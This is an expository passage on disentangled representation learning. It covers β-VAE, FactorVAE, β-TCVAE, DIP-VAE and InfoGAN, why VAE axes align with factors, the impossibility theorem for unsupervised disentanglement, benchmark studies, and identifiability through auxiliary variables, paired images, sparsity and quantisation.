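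*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the same effect differently. Up to a constant, the β-VAE's objective is an ordinary evidence lower bound with a narrower prior, plus β − 1 times the entropy of q(z|x). For a Gaussian prior, the narrowing only changes the scale of the codes. The entropy term directly rewards adding noise to them.

### Raising the capacity gradually

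None of the three parts can be negative, so the average KL is an upper limit on the information that the code carries about an image. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, use it as a capacity control:

cost = −E[log p(x|z)] + γ × |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

The target C rises during training. For dSprites, it rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps, and γ was 1,000, which was large enough to keep the divergence close to C. Other researchers call this model AnnealedVAE.

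Burgess and colleagues reasoned that a network with little capacity will first encode whatever improves the reconstruction most, then add other factors as its capacity grows. To check the order, they gave a decoder the true values of the dSprites factors, with an adjustable amount of noise on each. Below 5 nats, only horizontal and vertical position got through. Scale began to appear at about 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. The experiment establishes which factors are most worth encoding, but it cannot show that an encoder would separate them, because the decoder received them already separated.

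They trained the full model on a coloured version of dSprites. Its traversals changed position, size, shape and rotation one at a time, and the reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals. They gave no disentanglement scores, so the evidence is only visual. The schedule for C also has to be set by hand. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that such schedules are hard to control across different datasets. It instead increases the capacity automatically, using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps.

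### Penalising only the dependence

If the extra weight on information does the damage, an obvious remedy is to put extra weight only on the total correlation. Two groups did this independently in 2018. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE minimises

cost = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + γ × TC(z).

The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues splits the KL term into three parts and multiplies one of them, the total correlation, by β, leaving the other two at weight 1. Its objective is the same as FactorVAE's when β = 1 + γ. The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to estimate because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset.

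FactorVAE trains a second network, a *discriminator*, to estimate it:

1. Encode a batch of images and sample a code for each. These codes come from q(z).
2. Take another batch of codes and shuffle the values of each dimension separately among the images. This breaks the links between dimensions, so the shuffled codes come approximately from the product of the q(z_j).
3. Train the discriminator to output D(z), the probability that a code is unshuffled.
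4. Use the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over unshuffled codes as the total correlation.

The last step works because, for a perfect discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals the ratio of the two distributions. The method resembles Schmidhuber's contest but uses one discriminator instead of a predictor for each unit. Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ, so the penalty did push the sampled codes towards independence.

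The β-TCVAE needs no second network. For a code z_i sampled from image x_i, in a batch of M images out of N, it uses

log q(z_i) ≈ log[(1/NM) × Σ_j q(z_i|x_j)],

where the sum runs over the batch. The exact value would be an average over the whole dataset, and most of it may come from x_i itself. A batch chosen without regard to x_i would usually miss that image and make q(z_i) look far too small. Chen and colleagues therefore always include it, and the factor 1/N corrects for doing so. The estimate is still too low on average. They use the same approach for each dimension on its own.

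On dSprites, Kim and Mnih compared the two penalties at about the same reconstruction error. FactorVAE averaged 0.82 on the FactorVAE score at its best setting, against 0.73 for the β-VAE. Both models found position and scale but had trouble with shape and rotation. On pictures of coloured 3D shapes, the two had similar top scores, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error.

Chen and colleagues scored models by the mutual information gap. The β-TCVAE had the highest median gap on both dSprites and rendered faces, but about half of its runs could still do poorly. Models with a lower total correlation tended to have a higher gap, and this relation was strong for the β-TCVAE and weaker for the β-VAE. This is good evidence that penalising dependence helps on data whose factors are independent. When they made the factors of the face images dependent, fewer runs succeeded. Removing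 the penalty on information made no significant difference, so the ordinary weight of 1 appears harmless.

These comparisons don't settle which method is best. Chen and colleagues found that FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites, but they used fully connected networks there, while Kim and Mnih used convolutional ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 12,000 models and found that the choice of method mattered less than the settings and the random seed (*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*).

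Total correlation can also be low when the representation is useless. Kim and Mnih point out that it is zero if all but one of the dimensions carry only noise. Chen and colleagues list fifteen attributes that a β-TCVAE found in photographs, where there were no true factors to check against, but some of these attributes shared a dimension. One dimension controlled both smiles and shadow. Another controlled both moustaches and glasses, so labelling it "moustache" would be wrong for faces with glasses.

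### Penalising covariance

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, chose a simpler target than full independence. Their DIP-VAE adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

penalty = λ_od × Σ_{i≠j} (Cov_ij)² + λ_d × Σ_i (Cov_ii − 1)².

The λ_od term pushes the covariance between different dimensions towards 0, and the λ_d term pushes the variance of each dimension towards 1. A batch of images is enough to estimate both terms without a discriminator.

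There are two versions. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the mean code, and DIP-VAE-II to the sampled code. Since the encoder adds independent noise to each dimension,

Cov(z) = Cov(μ) + a diagonal matrix of average noise variances.

The mean code and the sampled code therefore have the same covariances between dimensions and differ only in their variances. In the example of the property stored twice, the covariance is 0.8 for both codes, but each variance is 0.8 for the mean code and 1 for the sampled code.

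The difference between DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II matters when there are more latent dimensions than factors. DIP-VAE-I requires the mean of every dimension to vary from image to image, so a model with ten dimensions and five factors has to encode something in the extra five, and may split one factor across several dimensions. DIP-VAE-II lets a dimension satisfy the penalty with noise alone. Kumar and colleagues recommend it for such cases.

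Kumar and colleagues reported better disentanglement than the β-VAE, with generated images as good as those of an ordinary variational autoencoder. The image quality would be expected from the KL split, since the covariance penalty adds no extra penalty on information. The weakness of the covariance penalty is that uncorrelated dimensions can still be dependent. If z₁ is a standard Gaussian and z₂ = z₁² − 1, their covariance is zero although z₁ determines z₂ completely. Kumar and colleagues mention that third-order moments could also be penalised, which would catch this case, but their published losses penalise only covariance.

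### InfoGAN: rewarding information about chosen codes

InfoGAN starts from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. If V is the usual measure of how well the discriminator does, an InfoGAN generator minimises

V − λ × I(c; G(c, z)).

Here c is a short list of codes that the designer hopes will become interpretable, z is the remaining noise, and G(c, z) is the generated image. The designer draws the codes in c independently, so they need no penalty to make them independent. The extra term rewards the generator for making c visible in the image. *Where and What?* (2021) explains that training replaces the mutual information with a lower bound, computed with an auxiliary network that predicts c from the image.

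The β-VAE reduces the mutual information between a real image and its entire code, while InfoGAN increases the mutual information between a generated image and a few chosen codes, so that those codes have visible effects. In InfoGAN, the noise input determines all other detail.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, reported that the model separated writing style from digit shape in handwritten digits, and pose from lighting in rendered images. It also found hairstyles, glasses and emotions in celebrity photographs. Kim and Mnih later had less success with a more stable variant, which they tested on dSprites with four continuous codes and a three-way code meant for shape. It learned only scale as a separate factor and put information about position into the three-way code. They acknowledge that another architecture might have done better, though sensitivity to architecture would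 itself be a drawback. InfoGAN has no proper encoder, so reading the code of an existing photograph requires the auxiliary network.

### Why the axes sometimes match the factors

Low dependence does not explain why a latent dimension should stand for scale instead of a mixture of scale and position. As with the rectangles, the next layers can undo any rotation of the code, so reconstruction does not favour particular axes. If the encoder's noise can have any covariance, the KL term does not favour particular axes either, however large β is, because rotation leaves the standard Gaussian prior unchanged.

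In practice, encoders have a separate σ for each dimension, so the noise always lines up with the axes. Designers adopted this diagonal covariance mainly for convenience. Burgess and colleagues suspected that it also made the learned factors line up with the axes, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) worked out how in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

Their example is a decoder that turns two latent values into three outputs:

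(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise on x affects the outputs much more than noise on y. The expected squared error from the noise is

(4² + 3² + 5²)σ_x² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ_y² = 50σ_x² + 3σ_y².

With the means fixed, the KL penalty essentially fixes the product s = σ_x × σ_y, so the encoder can make one dimension more precise only by making the other noisier. The error is smallest, at about 24.5s, when x has less noise than y, with σ_x²/σ_y² = 3/50.

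Rotating the code by 45 degrees, and adjusting the decoder to match, gives two new dimensions that each have a substantial effect on the outputs, so neither can tolerate much noise. The error becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y², and its minimum is about 52.4s. Without noise the two versions would reconstruct equally well, but with noise the rotated version has more than twice the error. Training therefore favours axes that differ as much as possible in their effect on the output.

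In general, changing a latent dimension moves the output some distance in some direction, and the minimum error depends on the product of these distances across all dimensions. Rotating the code does not change the volume spanned by the movements, and for a given volume the product is smallest when the movements are perpendicular. In the example they are almost perpendicular, and a small further rotation would lower the error to about 23.2s.

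Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes data by perpendicular directions, first the one along which the data vary most, then the one with the most remaining variation, and so on. A variational autoencoder behaves similarly only near a given code, where its nonlinear decoder is approximately linear. The proof covers a simplified loss and assumes that each dimension is either precise or nearly pure noise. In the experiments, the simplified penalty stayed within 3 per cent of the real one for at least 90 per cent of training.

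Rolínek and colleagues then gave a β-VAE a full covariance matrix, which restores the symmetry. They measured disentanglement with a variant of the mutual information gap that handles continuous factors.

| Model | dSprites | Linear toy data | Nonlinear toy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

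With a full covariance, the β-VAE lost most or all of its advantage over a plain autoencoder. This strongly supports the explanation, because the two β-VAEs have the same kind of penalty and differ in the form of the noise. The 0.33 on dSprites also shows that alignment can be modest even on simple images.

The mechanism fails when two factors contribute equally to the variation in the data. Points spread evenly over a square have the same variance in every direction, so neither PCA nor the β-VAE can use variance to pick out the directions of its sides. On the linear toy data with two factors of equal scale, the average score was 0.51, and different runs produced axes at arbitrary angles. The average rose to 0.76 when one factor was 1.2 times as large as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as large. Rolínek and colleagues conclude that the β-VAE separates factors by their variance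 and not by their independence. If so, its success depends on the relative size of the factors, which is unrelated to whether they are meaningful.

Differences in variance are probably not the whole explanation. If they were, horizontal and vertical position in dSprites should be hard to separate, since Burgess and colleagues found that their model always divided its early capacity equally between the two. Yet the best models of Kim and Mnih gave each its own dimension. Some other property of the images or the networks presumably helps, but the linear theory does not identify it.

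If the penalty strength β is too small, the noise has too little effect to align the axes. If β is too large, the code has fewer active dimensions than there are factors, and some factors are lost.

### Current uses

Researchers still use these penalties, mostly as parts of newer methods for disentangling images. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) combines FactorVAE's discriminator with InfoGAN. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* applies the total correlation penalty to discrete codes, which connects it to latent quantisation, a method that restricts each dimension to a few values. *L-VAE* (2025) learns the weight β during training instead of leaving it to the designer. Covariance penalties have also been used in language models. Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer, was trained with a penalty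 on the covariance between two sets of units.

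## Why independence does not single out the true factors

A penalty on total correlation can make the sampled codes nearly independent. Step 2 of the claim requires more, because the independent dimensions also have to be the factors that generated the data. The argument that independence cannot guarantee this has four premises:

1. Some process generates each image from independent factors, such as scale and rotation.
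2. The training method receives the images but not the factors.
3. For any set of independent factors, there are other independent variables, each a mixture of all the factors, from which some decoder generates the same images with the same probabilities.
4. A method that looks only for independence has no reason to prefer the factors to the mixtures.

If all four premises hold, the dimensions' independence is no evidence that any of them stands for a factor. The first two premises describe training without labels, and the fourth follows from the third. The argument therefore depends on whether the third is true, which in turn depends on how the process combines the factors.

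### Linear mixtures can be unmixed

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources from mixed signals. In the linear version, each signal is a weighted sum of the sources, as when several microphones record several speakers. As with the rectangle coordinates, Gaussian sources with equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so no method can recover the original axes from the data.

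Other distributions do not have this symmetry. Suppose two factors are uniform, so their values fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. When one new coordinate is at its extreme, the other must be at its midpoint, so the two are dependent, even though their covariance is still zero.

In 1994 Pierre Comon proved the general result. If at most one source is Gaussian, independent outputs of a linear unmixing must be the sources themselves, up to order and scale. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. For two sources it goes as follows. The analyst first rescales the data so that the signals are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation by some angle θ unknown:

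y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Write L₁ and L₂ for the log-densities of the sources. The same derivative also equals

sin θ cos θ × [L₂″(s₂) − L₁″(s₁)].

This is zero everywhere only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees or L₁″ and L₂″ equal the same constant. In the first case, the outputs are the sources, possibly swapped or with reversed signs. The second case happens only if both sources are Gaussian. For linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, premise 3 is therefore false, and independence does single out the true factors.

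### Nonlinear mixtures cannot, in general

A theory of disentanglement has to allow nonlinear mixtures, because images are not weighted sums of scale and rotation. The result does not hold for such mixtures. Suppose we record each adult's height and the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. The percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so no information is lost. We could equally have recorded weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. The two variables in each pair are independent, and both pairs describe the same people, so independence gives no reason to prefer either pair.

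Georges Darmois published this construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that it leads to the absurd result that any observed variable could count as an independent component. Non-Gaussian sources do not help, because rescaling each variable separately with a nonlinear function can give it any continuous distribution without affecting independence. The wrong components can therefore have exactly the same distributions as the right ones.

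The construction also produces independent outputs when the sources are dependent, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes. Finding independent dimensions is therefore not evidence that independent factors exist.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. Let z be a vector of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

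- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so its coordinates are also independent.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point.

In the example of height and weight, one of the two recorded variables was left unmixed. The theorem is stronger because every new coordinate mixes all the factors. The proof builds f in four steps:

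1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, to each percentile. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. Standard Gaussians remain independent under any such matrix.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time.

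Only the third step mixes the coordinates. The other steps rescale each coordinate separately, which cannot create dependence between them. Infinitely many orthogonal matrices have no zero entries, so there are infinitely many such functions.

For any decoder that turns z into images, there is a second decoder that receives f(z), applies the inverse of f, and then does what the first decoder does. Both generate the same images with the same probabilities, so more images would not help to tell them apart. A code that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), so a method that uses only images cannot be right both when the true factors are z and when they are f(z).

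### A worked case with two factors

Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions, u₁ and u₂, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The percentiles are then the positions themselves, so the first step changes nothing. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the new codes are

c₁ = Φ((a − b)/√2), c₂ = Φ((a + b)/√2),

where a = Φ⁻¹(u₁) and b = Φ⁻¹(u₂). The table follows the calculation when the object moves horizontally from 0.50 to 0.84 and its vertical position stays at 0.50.

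| Stage | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Positions (u₁, u₂) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.50) |
| Gaussian values (a, b) | (0, 0) | (0.99, 0) |
| Rotated values | (0, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| New codes (c₁, c₂) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.76, 0.76) |

A horizontal move changes both codes by the same amount. Conversely, raising c₂ from 0.50 to 0.76 while c₁ stays at 0.50 moves the object diagonally, from (0.50, 0.50) to about (0.69, 0.69). Yet c₁ and c₂ are independent and uniform, just as the positions were. Rotating the square directly would have produced the dependent coordinates of the diamond, but rotating the Gaussian values instead keeps the codes independent.

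The new codes have a total correlation of zero, the best possible value. But each position shares about 0.35 nats of information with each code, so the mutual information gap is also zero, which is the worst possible value. A designer who could measure only the dependence between codes could not tell these codes from the true positions.

Choosing between sets of independent factors requires an *inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions over others that does not come from the data. For example, a network that learns horizontal and vertical movements more easily than diagonal ones would have a useful bias here. Locatello and colleagues stress that the data must also have the structure that the bias favours.

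### Twelve thousand models

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods happen to have the right biases for the usual benchmarks. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained models with six methods that change the loss of the variational autoencoder, including AnnealedVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE, counted separately. They used six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. (The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.) Three of the datasets were harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. Every model had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions. They evaluated the models with six scores: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, the mutual information gap, modularity, DCI disentanglement and SAP.

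On average, the choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. The objective's share varied widely. For BetaVAE scores, it was 1 per cent on Cars3D, a set of car images, and 89 per cent on the *Scream* version of dSprites. No method was consistently best, and a lucky run at a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run at a good one.

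Such variation would not be a serious problem if people could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared the disentanglement scores with four quantities that need no labels: reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and total correlation. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern. In particular, the link that Chen and colleagues found between low total correlation and a high mutual information gap evidently does not hold widely enough to be useful for selecting models.

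Another approach is to find good settings on a labelled dataset and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, Locatello and colleagues picked a dataset, a score and a seed at random, and found the method and strength that scored highest there. They then trained with a different seed and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the selected settings did at least as well as the random choice.

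| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random choice would succeed about half the time. Labels on the same dataset clearly help, but someone who has them does not need an unsupervised method. For a new dataset without labels, the gain over a random choice is small. Locatello and colleagues obtained similar figures in their extended 2020 study, which covered more than 14,000 models and added an eighth dataset. The success rate was 81.9 per cent when the dataset and score stayed the same and 52.7 per cent when both changed.

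### Independent when sampled, dependent when read

Locatello and colleagues also tested step 1 of the claim, whether the penalties achieve independence. To measure dependence, they encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a Gaussian to the codes and calculated its total correlation. As the penalty grew stronger, dependence generally fell in the sampled codes but rose in the mean codes, which people usually read. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, with low values throughout, as expected, because it penalises the covariance of the mean code directly. DIP-VAE-II, which penalises the sampled code, gave nearly independent mean codes on only some datasets.

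Noise can hide a dependence between two dimensions. Suppose the mean of the first dimension has variance 0.9 across the dataset, and its noise has variance 0.1. The second dimension is almost unused, since its mean is always one hundredth of the first mean and its noise has variance 1. The two means are perfectly correlated, but the correlation between the sampled values is only about 0.009, because nearly all the variance in the second dimension is noise.

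Unused dimensions seem to account for much of the effect. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) separated the active dimensions of trained models from the passive ones, which carry almost nothing but noise. In the mean codes, the average correlation between active dimensions was only 0.03 to 0.04. Passive dimensions had correlations of 0.17 to 0.23, both with the active dimensions and with one another. Since correlation ignores scale, a high value can come from a signal too faint to matter. The rise in dependence is therefore less alarming if people discard the passive dimensions before interpreting the rest. Total correlation over all the means is a poor guide to whether the active dimensions are independent.

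### Agreement between scores, and the benefit for learning

All the scores except modularity tended to rank models similarly. They agreed strongly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, and mildly on the other datasets. The BetaVAE score agreed most closely with the FactorVAE score, and the mutual information gap agreed most closely with DCI disentanglement.

Even closely related scores can disagree about individual models. In the extended study, Locatello and colleagues show two models of coloured 3D shapes whose traversals look about equally good. The first has a mutual information gap of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77. The second has 0.33 and 0.94, so the two scores rank the models in opposite orders. They can disagree because the gap measures completeness. When Locatello and colleagues calculated the scores from the same table of units and factors, the gap followed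 DCI completeness much more closely than DCI disentanglement. For labelling units, DCI disentanglement is therefore the more relevant score, and the second model does better on it.

A common argument for disentanglement is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the codes. They defined efficiency as accuracy after 100 examples divided by accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. There were hints of a benefit on the coloured 3D shapes when the classifier was a set of decision trees, but it did not appear consistently elsewhere.

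This null result has two weaknesses. First, a code can score well on the ratio by being equally bad with few and many examples, as some AnnealedVAE models did. Second, few of the models were well disentangled, so the study could easily have missed a benefit that requires very good codes. The extended version also cites compelling evidence of benefits for fairness and for abstract visual reasoning, where a task depends directly on how the code is organised. Some of the same researchers co-wrote the studies it cites. None of this shows whether people find a disentangled code easier to read, which the study did not test.

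### How far the negative results reach

Critics can accept the theorem and still doubt that it matters in practice, because it covers every possible way of generating data, including ones that no camera or physical process would produce. The function f that mixes the positions in the worked case is smooth, but real images might have properties that rule out such mixtures or make them hard for a network to learn. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* made this point about ICA well before the theorem. It argued that suitable regularisation can approximately recover the sources if the mixture is not too strongly nonlinear, and demonstrated this on a real mixture of images.

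Locatello and colleagues concede much of this in a 2020 commentary. They write that the theorem does not account for the structure that real generative processes may have, and that in practice inductive biases may be enough for some models to learn the true factors instead of a mixture of them. But they maintain that researchers should state which biases they rely on, and that choosing a good model without labels remains an unsolved problem. Later theory supports both sides. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that certain assumptions about the mixing alone are enough to recover the sources, while *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolvable without additional structure.

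The experiment has limits, most of which Locatello and colleagues list. They tried one convolutional architecture, one number of latent dimensions and a fixed range of penalty strengths, so a method could have done better with other choices. They trained the β-TCVAE on batches of 64 images, whereas its designers had used 2,048. These choices make any ranking of the methods less reliable, along with the exact figures of 37 and 59 per cent. They do much less to explain why results varied so much between seeds when the settings were identical.

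The datasets were also mostly synthetic, with a few independent and uniformly distributed factors. This limits what the study can establish about natural images, but the test is still fair to these methods, because a penalty on dependence should work best when the true factors are independent.

### Changing the images but not the factors

If the methods succeed because the images suit their biases, a small change to the images should make them fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this prediction in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. The prediction follows from their earlier finding that a β-VAE aligns its axes with directions of variation, not with independent factors as such.

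They trained a β-VAE several times and kept one well-disentangled run and one badly entangled run. They then trained another network to alter each image slightly, so that the entangled code became better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse. Finally, they trained new models from scratch on the altered images. The factors were the same as before and still independent. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives the average mutual information gap on the coloured 3D shapes, over ten seeds.

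| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The alteration did not harm PCL, which uses the way factors change over time and is not a variational autoencoder. The other three methods lost most of their success, although noise of the same size did not harm them. A stronger penalty restored some of their success, but mainly in runs with too few active dimensions left to represent all the factors.

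Since the factors were equally independent in all three versions of these images, this is strong evidence that the autoencoders had relied on a convenient pattern of variation and not on independence. The dSprites results also support this, but less clearly. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on the altered images, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14, and FactorVAE scored slightly lower with noise than with the alteration. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether natural data have the same convenient pattern. Without evidence that they do, a β-VAE's success on benchmark images gives little reason to expect that its dimensions will match the factors in a new collection of photographs.

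## Assumptions and labels that make the factors recoverable

The impossibility theorem covers methods that receive only images and assume only that the factors are independent. Extra information about the factors, or a restriction on how they produce the images, can exclude mixtures of the factors that such a method cannot distinguish from the true factors. If it excludes all of these mixtures, the factors are *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine them except for their order and the scale of each one.

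### A variable that changes the factors' distributions

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each observation comes with a second observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of recording. The factors must be independent once u is known,

p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) × … × p(z_n|u),

and their distributions must change with u. The resulting model, iVAE, is a variational autoencoder in which this conditional distribution, learned during training, replaces the fixed prior.

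Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1 in a first recording period, and one of them has variance 4 in a second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives coordinates that are independent in the first period but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Requiring a model's coordinates to be independent in both periods therefore rules out the rotation. If only the means differ between the periods, the rotated coordinates are independent in both, so the requirement does not rule out the rotation.

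Two periods are enough here because only a rotation was unknown. For arbitrary nonlinear mixtures, the theorem requires u to take at least nk + 1 values, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of parameters in each factor's distribution that depend on u. These parameters must also vary in sufficiently different ways across those values. For example, five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change need eleven values. Unlike in linear independent component analysis, the factors can all be Gaussian, as long as more than their means change.

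Khemakhem and colleagues tested this on five simulated factors, with 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each. They paired each recovered dimension with the factor it matched best and averaged the correlations. This *mean correlation* was above 0.95 for iVAE, while an ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. Only iVAE received the segment labels, so the comparison reflects the value of the labels as well as the training method.

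The guarantee also assumes ideal conditions. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists them: a decoder that can represent any function, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of codes, infinite data, and training that finds the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew a claim that the proof covers discrete observations after finding an error, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible with such data too.

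The factors may be correlated overall if u explains the whole correlation. For example, melons are large and green and cherries are small and red, so size and colour are correlated across a collection of both. If u is the type of fruit, the assumption holds as long as size and colour are independent within each type. It fails if the larger melons are also the greener ones. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the factorised prior cannot capture such dependencies.

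### Pairs of images and a few labels

Neighbouring frames of a video usually differ in only a few factors. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), by Locatello and colleagues, uses pairs of images that share some but not all factors, and nobody has to specify which factors they share.

In the worked example of the mixed position codes, a horizontal move changed both codes, but it changes only one coordinate of the true code. A method that looks for codes in which each pair differs in only one coordinate can therefore reject the mixture.

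The guarantee requires some knowledge of how many factors change. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), this number has to be known for each pair, though it may differ between pairs. The practical algorithm estimates it instead:

1. Encode both images, which gives two distributions for each latent dimension.
2. Measure the divergence between the two distributions. As *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) explains, the dimensions with the smallest divergence count as shared.
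3. Average the two distributions on each shared dimension, so that both images have the same code there.
4. Decode both images and apply the β-VAE loss.

If a mixed code needs two changing dimensions to describe one changing factor, averaging either of them removes information that the decoder needs.

The method cannot separate factors that always change together, such as position and rotation in a video where the object turns whenever it moves. Suitable pairs may also not exist. For example, nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex or ethnicity and everything else unchanged.

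Labels are the most direct way to rule out the rotation, because they show which way each axis should point. If the only uncertainty is a rotation of two dimensions, only one angle is unknown, and a few labelled images should be enough to estimate it. A nonlinear mixture has more unknowns, so it needs more labels.

### Sparse effects and quantised codes

Other methods restrict the network instead of requiring extra observations. In 2021 Travers Rhodes and Daniel Lee penalised the sum of the absolute values in the decoder's *Jacobian*, the table of how much each output changes when each latent dimension changes slightly. This penalty favours latent dimensions that each affect few pixels.

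Suppose an image has two pixels and each factor controls one of them. The Jacobian has entries of 1, 0, 0 and 1, whose sizes sum to 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, all four entries have size 0.71, and the sum rises to 2.83. The penalty favours the smaller sum, so it selects the true axes. Now suppose one factor is overall brightness and the other is the contrast between the pixels. Each factor affects both pixels, so the sum is 2.83 for the true axes and 2 for the rotated ones, and the penalty selects the wrong axes. The penalty is therefore better suited to factors that each affect a separate object or part of a scene than to factors such as lighting, which affect the whole picture. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* proves that a related sparsity condition can identify the sources, but it also assumes they are independent.

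Latent quantisation, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each latent dimension its own short list of permitted values. Suppose two factors have three values each, so the data form a three-by-three grid. If the grid is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate takes five values, and a dimension with only three permitted values cannot represent them all. Quantisation still allows some mixtures, because a network could assign the nine factor combinations to the nine pairs of latent values in any order. Hsu and colleagues therefore also penalise large weights heavily, to discourage irregular assignments. The support for this method is empirical. They reported near-perfect modularity on coloured 3D shapes, which is good evidence for data of that kind. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* adds a total correlation penalty, which brings back the assumption that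 the factors are independent.

### When large objects are usually red

If most of the large objects in a dataset are red, size and colour are still two factors, but they are dependent, so a penalty on dependence penalises the true code. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove that such correlations can make training favour entanglement. If the model's prior has independent dimensions, the model can match the data perfectly only with an entangled code. A disentangled model would generate small red objects and large blue ones too often.

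Their proof shows that a disentangled model's expected log-probability falls short of the best possible value by at least the total correlation of the factors. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.51 nats per image. The sum and difference of these factors are independent, so a code that uses them has no such shortfall. The loss is therefore lower for this mixture than for the true code, whereas in the impossibility theorem it was the same for the true code and the mixtures.

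Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. In each dataset, they correlated one pair of factors by choosing images so that most had values of the two factors close to a line. The spread around this line, σ, is given as a fraction of the factors' range. They then scored how strongly two factors rely on the same latent dimensions, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

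| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 (strong) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 (weak) | No correlation | Typical other pair at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3D shapes: colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | not tested | not tested | 0.07 |
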